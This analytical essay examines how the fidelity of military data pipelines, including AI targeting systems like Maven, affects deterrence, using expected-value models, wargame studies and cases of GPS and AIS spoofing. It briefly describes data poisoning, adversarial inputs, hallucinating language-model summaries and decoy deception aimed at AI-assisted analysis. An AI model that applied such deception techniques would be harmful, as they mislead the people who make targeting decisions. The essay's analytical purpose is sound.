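# Data Fidelity and the Reliability of Military Data Pipelines as a Component of Deterrence

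## Deterrence, command and control, and the meaning of data fidelity

Data fidelity is how closely data match the world when an armed force acts on them. High-fidelity data are accurate, current, complete and unaltered. A data pipeline is the chain of sensors, networks, databases, software and analysts that carries reports of an event to the commander who must decide how to respond. Over the past decade, armed forces have added AI models to these pipelines to label images, combine reports from different sensors and propose targets.

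Data fidelity matters to deterrence because deterrence depends on what governments believe. A government holds back from attacking when it expects the defender to detect the attack, interpret it correctly and respond, and the defender can do none of this without sound data. The defender's own restraint also depends on data, since a government that wrongly believes an attack has begun may use force against a rival that has done nothing. Some officials now link data to deterrence. Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in the foreword to the Department of the Air Force's data strategy (2026) that treating data as a strategic asset is "essential for integrated deterrence", but he gave no evidence there for the claim.

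### The vocabulary of deterrence

The economist Thomas Schelling described deterrence in *Arms and Influence* (1966) as preventing an action through fear of its consequences. The political scientist Glenn Snyder had already distinguished two ways of producing that fear in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial works mainly by lowering the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, for example with tanks behind a border, air defences, or mines in a strait. Deterrence by punishment works mainly by raising the attacker's estimate of the harm it would suffer in retaliation. That retaliation may fall far from the battlefield and need not save the territory under attack.

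The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) adds that the defender's forces must be in or near the likely place of attack, and that the attacker must know they can inflict serious losses there. It also argues that denial's trigger is hard to misunderstand because it is physical contact with an invader. This is most plausible for infantry on a land border. An air-defence battery fires on a radar track, so an unclear track makes the trigger unclear too.

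The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives the condition for success as an inequality:

(probability that the defender carries out the threat × cost to the attacker if so) > (probability that the attack succeeds × benefit of success)

The first term, credibility, is the attacker's belief that the defender will carry out its threats. It depends on the defender's forces, its will, and its ability to tell when to act. All four terms are the attacker's estimates, so a strong defender can still fail to deter an attacker who misjudges it.

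The inequality compares the harm a rival would suffer by attacking with what it would gain, but omits the harm it might suffer if it held back. A rival who expects to be punished anyway has little reason for restraint. Schelling therefore insisted that a threat needs an assurance that the defender will meet restraint with restraint. The threat "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who stops can expect to live. A defender whose sensors cannot distinguish a halted column from an advancing one will have trouble keeping that promise, even if it is sincere.

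Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling illustrated its absence with an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he suspects that the other is about to shoot out of the same suspicion. Better information about each other's intentions would end the danger.

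States form these judgements through command and control, the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to understand a situation and direct forces. A decision-support system is command-and-control software that gathers and analyses data and proposes conclusions or options to a human decision-maker.

### One satellite image, from collection to record

Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound near a coast, with four long vehicles parked beside a building. At *collection*, the sensor turns light into numbers, and software attaches a time and a position. Cloud or shadow can obscure the image, and a position error can place a good image in the wrong location. The image also captures only a single instant, so it does not show what the vehicles do between satellite passes.

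*Transmission* takes the image through relays and a ground station, usually in compressed and encrypted form. The image may arrive late or lose fine detail, or an enemy may jam the link so that it never arrives. In *storage*, the image joins a database that already has an entry for the compound, with its coordinates, supposed function and perhaps the date of the last check. A user who opens the file then sees the new observation alongside an old judgement.

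*Data fusion* combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is present and where. For example, an aircraft's radar may pick up a moving convoy while an intercepted radio call mentions a delivery. Before combining the reports, the software must determine whether they concern the same vehicles. If it wrongly joins reports about two different convoys, it produces a single convoy that does not exist, and the error is more persuasive because several sources appear to support it.

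During *model analysis*, a computer-vision model compares the picture with patterns it learned from labelled training images. It draws a box around each vehicle and assigns it a class, such as "missile launcher", and a score. The score reflects how strongly the shape resembles training examples of launchers. It does not indicate whether the vehicles are plywood decoys, or whether the file is the one the satellite sent.

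*Presentation* reduces all this to something a busy officer can read. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. There are good reasons to simplify. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites research that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, and argues that detailed data should flow up the chain of command while short, selected guidance flows down. But a yellow box can look the same whether the record behind it is a day old or ten years old, unless the designers chose to show the age.

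Several people and offices contribute to a US targeting decision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, following the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes six steps. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, together with a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. A planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for the units. Everyone after the second step therefore works from the intelligence directorate's database.

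The last stage is *feedback*, in which analysts record the result of a strike or of a decision not to strike. If the model mislabelled a fuel truck as a launcher and nobody caught the error, the records will show that the compound has held a launcher. Later analysts may treat that record as fact, and later models may be trained on it.

### Six properties of data

Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, called for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. The term "good data" shows why this is needed, because it can refer to at least six properties, and data can have any one of them and lack another.

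| Property | Question it answers | Data that have it and lack another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the values match the thing they describe? | A correct minefield chart on a network that the patrol cannot reach: accurate, unavailable |
| Currency | Is the observation recent enough for this use? | A ship's position from two seconds ago, computed from a false navigation signal: current, inaccurate |
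| Completeness | Is anything missing that the user needs? | A survey of every building in a compound, ten years old: complete, out of date |
| Provenance | Where did the data come from, and what has anyone done to them since? | A fully documented report from an informant who lied: known provenance, inaccurate |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the data without authority? | Coordinates that a clerk mistyped and the system then sealed with a digital signature: intact, inaccurate |
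| Availability | Can the user get the data when they matter? | A target list that every headquarters can open, without its no-strike entries: available, incomplete |

Provenance and availability are somewhat distinct from fidelity. Users judge fidelity by provenance, which shows, for instance, whether three agreeing reports are independent or copies of a single report. Availability determines whether anyone can use faithful data.

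The US Department of Defense set out its own list in an October 2020 data strategy with seven goals: data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure (VAULTIS). Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) noted at the time that the strategy gave few details about implementation. The strategy defines "trustworthy" to mean that users "can be confident in all aspects of data for decision-making". This describes the user's state of mind, but someone fooled by a well-made deception is also confident, so the goal needs a test of whether that confidence is justified.

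The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which superseded the 2020 strategy, came closer to supplying one. It kept the seven goals and added seven dimensions of data quality: accuracy, completeness, conformity, consistency, uniqueness, integrity and timeliness. Under accuracy, for example, it has data owners ask how often values match "ground truth", meaning the facts as a direct check would find them. It uses "integrity" to mean that a data set's pedigree, provenance and lineage are known and fit the relevant rules. The narrower computer-security sense given in the table is more useful here because it distinguishes a file that someone has altered from a file of unknown origin. The strategy's "timeliness" measures the time between an event and the data's availability for use. An entry that an analyst filed within the hour in 2013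 will always score well by that measure, even if the building it describes has since changed hands, so finding outdated entries requires checking currency as well.

The Department of the Air Force's data strategy distinguishes between provenance, lineage and pedigree. Provenance is the source system or organisation, lineage is the path the data took and the transformations along it, and pedigree is an assessment of the quality of both. According to the strategy, most of the service's data cannot be found or accessed because it is poorly tagged and catalogued. The strategy excludes data and systems that belong to the intelligence agencies, which answer to the Director of National Intelligence. A target record from one of those agencies can therefore inform an Air Force decision without being subject to the Air Force's rules on data quality.

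The department-wide 2023 strategy was still in force in April 2026, when the Air Force listed a new "2026 Data Strategy for the Department of War" as pending. (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The Department of War (2026) has pushed hardest on access to data. In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every component to deliver its data catalogues within 30 days and gave officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office seven days to justify the refusal. The memorandum's paragraph on data does not specify how accurate or current the data must be. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Wider access may well help people notice bad records, but it also spreads those records to more users.

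### Four sources of failure

Neglect is the failure to check or update data. It leaves stale records, which are entries that were once correct but no longer are. According to Defense One's account of the preliminary investigation, the 2026 US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, appears to have begun with a stale record. Accident covers unintended faults and slips, such as a drifting sensor, two transposed digits in a coordinate, or an operator loading test data into a live system.

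A rival can deceive a military data pipeline at several stages. Decoys and camouflage change what a sensor observes and require no access to any computer. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real. An attacker can also alter an input so that a trained model misreads it, which is called an adversarial input, or plant false or crafted material in the data the model learns from or retrieves answers from, which is called data poisoning.

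The AI system can also introduce errors when its input data has perfect fidelity, so that an officer still receives false information. A vision model may mistake a bus for a launcher in a clear photograph, and a language model may summarize reports and include a statement that none of them contains. Whether the error does harm then depends on the people who read the output and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The scholars Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, cited by Matei and Reed, warn that this tendency could leave AI systems in de facto command of human teams.

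The Department of Defense groups several of these causes together when it asks, under integrity, whether data could be "tampered with, misreported, degraded, corrupted, poisoned, or otherwise altered". That question is a sensible prompt for an inspector but too broad for choosing a remedy. A cryptographic check can show that nobody has altered a file since an analyst stored it, but it will also pass a stale record, a photograph of a decoy and a model's mistaken output, because in each case the file is exactly what the system received or produced. Periodic re-survey corrects records that have become outdated through neglect but does little against a spoofed signal that arrives during an attack. The causes also combine. A rival who learns that a database is years behind can move a headquarters out of a listed building and rely on the old entry to mislead the database's users.

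### Decision-support systems in use in 2026

Maven began in April 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over the work. The Maven Smart System now draws on satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, according to a Reuters dispatch in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Palantir put the number of sources above 150 in its demonstrations, Tom's Hardware reported. According to Defense One, the system's three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike. It generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. Claude, Anthropic's language model, serves as an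 interface that helps coordinate the other modules and, by Defense One's account, does not itself recommend targets. Claude may not remain in the system, because by March 2026 the Pentagon had deemed Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safety guardrails.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported a rise from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it stable long-term funding. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quoted Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Stanley heads the office that the department renamed the Super Intelligence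 Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office also supports the War Data Platform, a restructured version of the department's older analytics platform, Advana. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the office's data work reaches 800 sources and about 3 million users. As more units depend on shared sources and on one system instead of several, they have fewer chances to notice that two systems disagree.

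Most published figures about Maven measure speed and volume. Matei and Reed cite reports that it cut the processing of satellite imagery for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. Stanley credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. These numbers come largely from officials and a supplier with reasons to promote the system, and none of them measures how many recommendations were correct. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, but the published figures do not show how much checking each approval involves at a rate of 340 targets a day.

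Ukraine's DELTA is the best-documented counterpart. Matei and Reed describe it as a cloud-based system that serves the whole Ukrainian military, with one application that detects enemy equipment in thousands of simultaneous video streams and another that processes drone footage for analysts. In a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA worked with 15 command-and-control systems from 10 countries. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025.

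The public record is thinner for other states. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) cites press reports of a Russian system intended to improve front-line decisions and a Chinese one that plans and coordinates mass air strikes. It also cites reporting on Israel's Lavender. In 2024, the magazine +972 drew on interviews with intelligence officers to describe Lavender as a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed this and called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The paper adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, so a state can now acquire some of this capability without building its own equivalent of Maven.

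## How data quality enters a rival's decision to attack

A simple model shows how data quality can change a rival's decision to attack. Suppose a rival gains B if its attack succeeds, loses C if the defender defeats or punishes it, and has S if it does not attack. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the defender will respond effectively. The rival attacks if

(1 − q)B − qC > S

The left side is the average result the rival expects from attacking. Solving for q gives the condition under which deterrence holds:

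q > (B − S) / (B + C)

A bigger prize raises this threshold, while a more damaging defeat or a more comfortable peace lowers it. When S is zero, the condition matches the inequality in the previous section, if we assume that an effective response both cancels the gain and inflicts the loss C. That assumption suits deterrence by denial. Under pure punishment, the attacker keeps what it took but also suffers the loss C, so q must exceed (B − S)/C. If S is zero and C is smaller than B, even certain punishment will not deter.

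There is little evidence that leaders make such calculations before a war, but the model helps trace what a data failure changes. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly used a decision tree to study how an attacker's perceptions of the defender's capabilities and likely responses would affect its choice of whether to use a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war.

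### The response as a chain of stages

To respond effectively, the defender must detect the attack, identify it as an attack, locate the forces involved, transmit that information to someone with authority, and act. The first four stages depend on the data pipeline, and the last depends mainly on weapons and will. If the stages succeed or fail independently, q is the product of their probabilities of success.

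| Case | Detect | Identify | Locate | Transmit | Act | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages sound | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Weak identification | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Weak identification, with a second independent source | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

If B is 100, C is 60 and S is zero, the threshold is 100/160, or 0.625. The sound pipeline meets this threshold but the pipeline with weak identification does not, so one weak data stage removes deterrence even though the defender's weapons and will are unchanged. The numbers are illustrative.

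The result also depends on the stakes. If the rival would lose 600 instead of 60 in a defeat, the threshold drops to 0.14, and identification could fall to about 0.18 before deterrence failed. Data quality therefore matters most when the rival thinks the prize is valuable and defeat is bearable, as it might in a quick seizure of an island, and least when it expects defeat to be ruinous.

Multiplying the five rates gives the correct q only if failures at different stages are independent, and real failures often share a cause. With identification at 0.70 and the other stages at 0.95, q could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two stages ever fail together, to 0.70, if the other stages fail only when identification also fails. The threshold of 0.625 lies inside that range, so a defender who knows only the success rate of each stage cannot tell whether deterrence holds.

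The rival may also choose when to attack. Suppose jamming cripples every stage one day in twenty and everything works on the other days. Each stage then has an average success rate of 0.95, and so does the whole pipeline. But a rival that controls the jammer will attack on a day when the pipeline is jammed and q is close to zero, so averages from peacetime exercises are a poor guide to how the pipeline will perform that day.

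Dependence between sources weakens redundancy too. The last row of the table adds a second source that also identifies 70 percent of attacks and whose misses are independent of the first's, so the two together miss 9 percent of attacks. If both sources rely on the same stale record, they miss the same attacks and q stays at 0.57.

Treating every stage as a pass or a fail also leaves out errors that carry through later stages. If the defender misidentifies a target, location, transmission and action can all work correctly and the defender will still strike the wrong target.

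### What the rival believes

The rival's belief about the defender's data can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | Rival believes the defender's data are reliable | Rival believes they are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Data are reliable** | Deterrence holds and would survive a test | The rival attacks and meets an effective response |
| **Data are unreliable** | Deterrence holds until the rival discovers the weakness | The rival attacks and probably succeeds |

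A rival that underestimates a pipeline's reliability can start a war that better information would have prevented. In the example, a rival that estimates q at 0.57 expects to gain about 9 by attacking, but if q is actually 0.77, it should expect to lose about 24. Repairing a pipeline in secret does not improve deterrence, because it does not change the rival's estimate. Demonstrating reliability without revealing secrets is difficult.

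A defender with poor data can still deter a rival that believes the data are good. Years without an attack then give the defender no reason to check its data, because it would see the same result if the data were good.

The best experimental evidence that a rival's belief matters comes from a wargame about nuclear command systems. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players form 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. They randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had a cyber exploit that would very likely cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. In the third group both sides had the exploit, and in the fourth neither did.

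In the more severe scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Of the teams with an exploit and no vulnerability, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of the teams with both. No team without an exploit used them. In the model's terms, the exploit lowered a team's estimate of q at the transmission and action stages, and the teams became more aggressive, as the formula predicts. The teams faced no live opponent and never found out whether the exploit would have worked, so only their belief in it could have changed their behaviour.

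The percentages represent only a few teams in each group. The exploit was a deliberate worst case, more effective than the researchers thought likely in practice, and it blocked launch orders, whereas a data attack would have corrupted the neighbour's information. The game is therefore evidence that a low estimate of q encourages aggression, but it does not show whether rivals would notice poor data.

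### Restraint that the defender may misread

So far S has been fixed, as if a rival who holds back is safe. To add the problem of assurance, let m be the rival's estimate of the chance that the defender mistakes restraint for attack, and L the rival's loss if the defender then strikes. The value of holding back is then

(1 − m)S − mL

With S at zero and L at 200, a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm makes holding back worth −20. This raises the threshold that q must reach from 0.625 to 0.75, so even the sound pipeline, with a q of 0.77, barely deters. With a one-in-five chance, the threshold rises to 0.875 and deterrence fails. Missed attacks can therefore weaken deterrence by lowering q, and false alarms can weaken it by raising the threshold.

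Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Suppose the defender sets its warning software to react to fainter signs of attack. Identification improves from 0.95 to 0.99 and q rises to 0.81, but the chance of a false alarm doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. A rival the defender previously deterred now has reason to strike, even though the defender misses fewer attacks.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) modelled an early version of this problem, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each chose between an all-out strike and waiting. The key quantity was the probability of an American strike at which striking first would seem as good to the Soviet government as waiting. False alarms of nuclear attack, discussed below, raise the perceived probability of a strike toward that threshold.

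### Interests and resolve

Some sceptics consider data a side issue because they think states fight over what they want and judge one another mainly by strength and will. Research on past crises gives this view some support. Signorino and Tarar (2006) tested a formal model of extended immediate deterrence, in which a defender tries to stop an attack that already threatens an ally or client. They found that decisions responded to the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers, trade and types of government, none of which measures the quality of the defender's information.

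Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is an even harder case, because Russia attacked although detection had worked almost perfectly. According to an article in Good Authority, a political science site, US officials used satellite images to expose Russia's build-up weeks before the invasion. Moscow did not deny the build-up, only that it was preparing to invade.

In the model, interests are part of B and S, and resolve is part of the final stage, action. Because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied, a rival who sees only an even chance that the defender will act will never put q above 0.5, however good the defender's sensors. Likewise, a determined defender who identifies only 70 percent of attacks cannot raise q above 0.7. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS),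 similarly treats will as important but dependent on capability, meaning a force's ability to survive and retaliate.

The objection still narrows the claim considerably. Better data will not stop a rival that doubts anyone will act, or that wants the prize enough to accept almost any loss, and mediocre data may be enough to deter one that expects catastrophic retaliation. Data quality can decide the outcome only when q is already near the threshold, and nobody has shown how often that happens in real crises.

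### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Another objection comes from Schelling, who argued that a defender could deter with a "threat that leaves something to chance". A rival may not believe that a defender would deliberately answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons, because doing so would be suicidal. But the defender can credibly take a step that might escalate out of control, such as moving forces into contact with the enemy. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) lists manipulating risk as one way to make a threat credible, alongside reducing one's own freedom of action and changing future payoffs. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) traces the risk to accidents and to leaders' control over themselves and others.

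On this view, an unreliable pipeline might even strengthen deterrence, since it makes accidents more likely. The formula seems to support this. If the rival's loss from a response rises to 2,000, the threshold drops below 0.05, so a one-in-twenty chance of disaster is enough to deter the rival.

But the risk deters only if it depends on what the rival does. If a faulty pipeline creates the same chance of accidental war whether or not the rival attacks, the expected loss is the same on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The rival is in greater danger but has no more reason to hold back. If attacking would destroy the weapons that might go off by mistake, the fault gives the rival a reason to attack. Schelling's threat works when danger rises as the rival advances and falls when it stops, so it depends on accurate data about the rival's movements, as his assurance does.

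### Better data and exposed arsenals

Accurate data help a defender track an invasion fleet, but they can also help an attacker target missile silos and submarines. Strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces are called counterforce strikes, and a state's ability to retaliate after suffering one is its second-strike capability. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals.

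According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary for the Belfer Center, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Hiding nuclear forces had also become harder, because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors had improved and the data they collect could be processed faster. Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile launchers is still a major challenge, but they note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine for periods of the Cold War.

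In the model, the state trying to deter is the one with the exposed arsenal. Its rival's estimate of q falls because the forces that would retaliate may not survive, and its own S falls because waiting now risks losing those forces. AI could add to both effects. Experts convened by RAND, a US research institute, warned that AI analysis and more sensor data could convince states that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that AI-processed intelligence and precise conventional weapons might put mobile nuclear forces at risk without anyone using a nuclear weapon first.

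Critics dispute how exposed these forces are. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press's article gave no technically valid basis for applying its conclusion to US missile submarines. The NIDS chapter describes an optimistic school that believes even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of nuclear retaliation is enough.

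Arithmetic with Lieber and Press's own figure partly supports the optimists. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying every silo is about 13 percent. A third warhead per silo raises it to about 82 percent. Extra warheads cannot destroy a missile whose position is missing from the attacker's database, so a disarming strike needs data that are nearly complete and current to the hour. The state hiding its missiles can exploit that need. According to a RAND report described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, AI will run swarms of decoys as well as find targets, and the fog of war might thicken as a result.

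Exposure may also lead to deliberate pre-emption less often than the theory suggests. In the wargame Schneider and colleagues ran, the teams that learned only of their own vulnerability never used nuclear weapons. About 60 percent of their players in the milder scenario, and 48 percent in the more severe one, thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained. But many teams in the game tried to get around the weakness by passing launch authority to lower commanders or automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear attack had occurred.

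Horowitz (2026) argues for a compatible conclusion. He suggests that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed, though he stresses that the evidence is early. The objection therefore stands in a modified form. Better data can make both sides less safe when the data expose retaliatory forces, and disaster may be most likely to come from the precautions the exposed state takes.

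### Evidence that an information advantage deters

Claims that data or AI strengthen deterrence are common, but most rest on argument rather than tests. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, proposes treating data resilience as combat power and writes that deterrence "increasingly rests on decision advantage", but does not test the claim. Mahnken, Sharp and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing Deterrence by Detection*, set out capabilities and organisations for watching the Indo-Pacific more closely.

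In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz (2025) argues that China's long-range missiles now threaten US forces travelling to a distant war. She says the United States may therefore need an AI-enabled network to find invading forces and fire on them within hours, which could help deter an attack on Taiwan or on NATO's eastern border. But she found no sign in public literature of a network on that scale, and she judges that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate one would be. Without those tools, she concludes, the United States could not confidently rely on such a network to deter an attack.

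The strongest statistical evidence concerns an older technology, reconnaissance satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that militarized disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential aggressor or the target had these satellites, and least likely when both did. Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that the result held after they accounted for alliances, power and proximity. They argue that satellites make surprise harder, so an invader needs a larger and riskier operation.

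The study measures whether states had satellites, not how accurate their data were or what AI added. States that can build satellites may also differ from others in ways the analysis missed. The study finds that an aggressor's satellites matter too, which suggests that the effect depends on more than the defender's ability to respond. Perhaps satellites give both sides a clearer view of the losses a war would bring. Satellites also have an unusual advantage as a deterrent, because they work even when everyone knows they are there. A rival can see that a satellite has passed overhead, but not how often the model analyzing its images is wrong.

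The 2022 invasion of Ukraine fell outside the study's period, and one case does not overturn a statistical pattern. Before the invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote that the size of the force needed "could give Putin pause", but they conceded that exposure is not always enough.

Researchers have done very little testing of how AI itself affects deterrence. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) called for more deterrence theory and wargames that account for AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes one attempt, a pair of crisis games run in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a nuclear-armed state with an ally under threat from a rival. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups that differed only in whether intelligence had established the extent of the rival's AI capabilities.

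In the opening round, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in strategy or in how hard they pressed the rival. Their later estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly either. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, however, the players facing unknown AI chose significantly harsher conventional responses. They described this as escalating to de-escalate, to make up for what they did not know. That result supports a narrow version of the belief argument, in which ignorance of a rival's systems makes a state more aggressive once fighting has begun.

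The games had only 29 players, so they could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. CSIS calls for more observations and a wider range of players. It also suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. Without that comparison, the games could not show whether AI deters anyone.

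## False sensor signals and how they pass through data fusion

Decoys, spoofing and adversarial inputs corrupt data at the sensor, before any check on the stored file can help. In the deterrence model above, a rival that can hide an attack has reason to lower its estimate of q, the chance of an effective response. A false signal of an attack raises m, the chance that the defender will strike a rival that has not attacked.

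### Decoys and disguise

A camera measures reflected light, and a person or a trained model infers the type of object from its shape and markings. Radar measures the range and bearing of objects that return an echo, and repeated measurements give a track. Neither instrument measures an object's purpose. A decoy copies the features observers use to recognise a real weapon, camouflage hides those features, and a disguise replaces them with those of something harmless.

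*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes how the Houthi movement in Yemen disguised uncrewed explosive boats used against merchant ships in the Red Sea. Some were fishing vessels like those that work the same coast every day, and some carried dummies that made them look crewed. A camera system that labels one of these fishing boats "fishing vessel" describes its appearance correctly but does not detect the explosives. At 40 knots, the boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes, which leaves little time to check the label.

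To expose a disguise, the defender has to measure something the disguise doesn't change. A boat disguised as a fishing vessel still has to head for its target. A plywood launcher never drives away, but one day without movement is weak evidence because real launchers also stay parked.

### False satellite-navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the exact time from differences in when signals arrive from several satellites. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and many civilian receivers cannot verify who sent them, so a stronger imitation can replace them. Jamming drowns out the real signals and leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing supplies a false position, which is more dangerous because the equipment still seems to work. A crew can detect the false position by comparing it with radar, a compass or a visible landmark, and an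 analyst ashore may notice that a ship's reported track jumps or crosses land.

GPS interference has troubled ships and aircraft since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By early 2026 it was "endemic" in parts of the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Middle East, according to an analyst at Windward, a shipping-intelligence firm, quoted in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). It grew sharply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, displays aboard ships in the region showed the ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian soil.

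Windward counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships on the first day. Lloyd's List Intelligence, using a different method, logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels by 3 March. Most lasted three to four hours, and the daily number rose from 350 to 672. Starboard Maritime Intelligence put the number of ships at 1,000 or more. *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* (The Insider, 2026) reports its analysts' view that the signals might come from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as well as Iran. Coastal states jam signals to throw off drones and satellite-guided weapons, so some of the bad data in the Gulf was probably a side effect of defence.

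Later figures are harder to reconcile. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British military office that relays warnings to merchant ships, stated on 7 August that interference reports remained below their March peak. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that an expert told a UK parliamentary hearing in November that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June. If the expert's figure is right, it must include ships at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf, because UKMTO recorded only about 1,450 full transits of the strait between 28 February and 6 August, roughly nine a day. UKMTO's total is a minimum, since it relies on ships' own position broadcasts and misses vessels that sail with their transmitters off.

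### False ship positions

Those broadcasts come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to avoid collisions. An AIS receiver records a radio message containing the ship's name, type, position, course and speed, but does not independently measure where the ship is. The position comes from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, and the crew enters the name and type. AIS receivers accept the message because the system was built for mariners who want others to see them.

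On the night of 18 June 2021, the tracking site Marine Traffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The track came within two nautical miles of the base, according to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. But Bateman (2021) reported in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed both ships in port at Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. Days later Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots, which Britain denied.

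Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, identified false tracks for nearly a hundred ships, almost all of them military and from more than a dozen countries, according to an interview carried by Iowa Public Radio (2021). Many of the tracks placed US and European warships in the waters around Crimea. Engadget reported more than 100 faked warship positions since August 2020, including those of the British aircraft carrier Queen Elizabeth and the US destroyer Roosevelt. Early in 2021, AIS data also falsely placed Swedish navy vessels in Russian waters off Kaliningrad.

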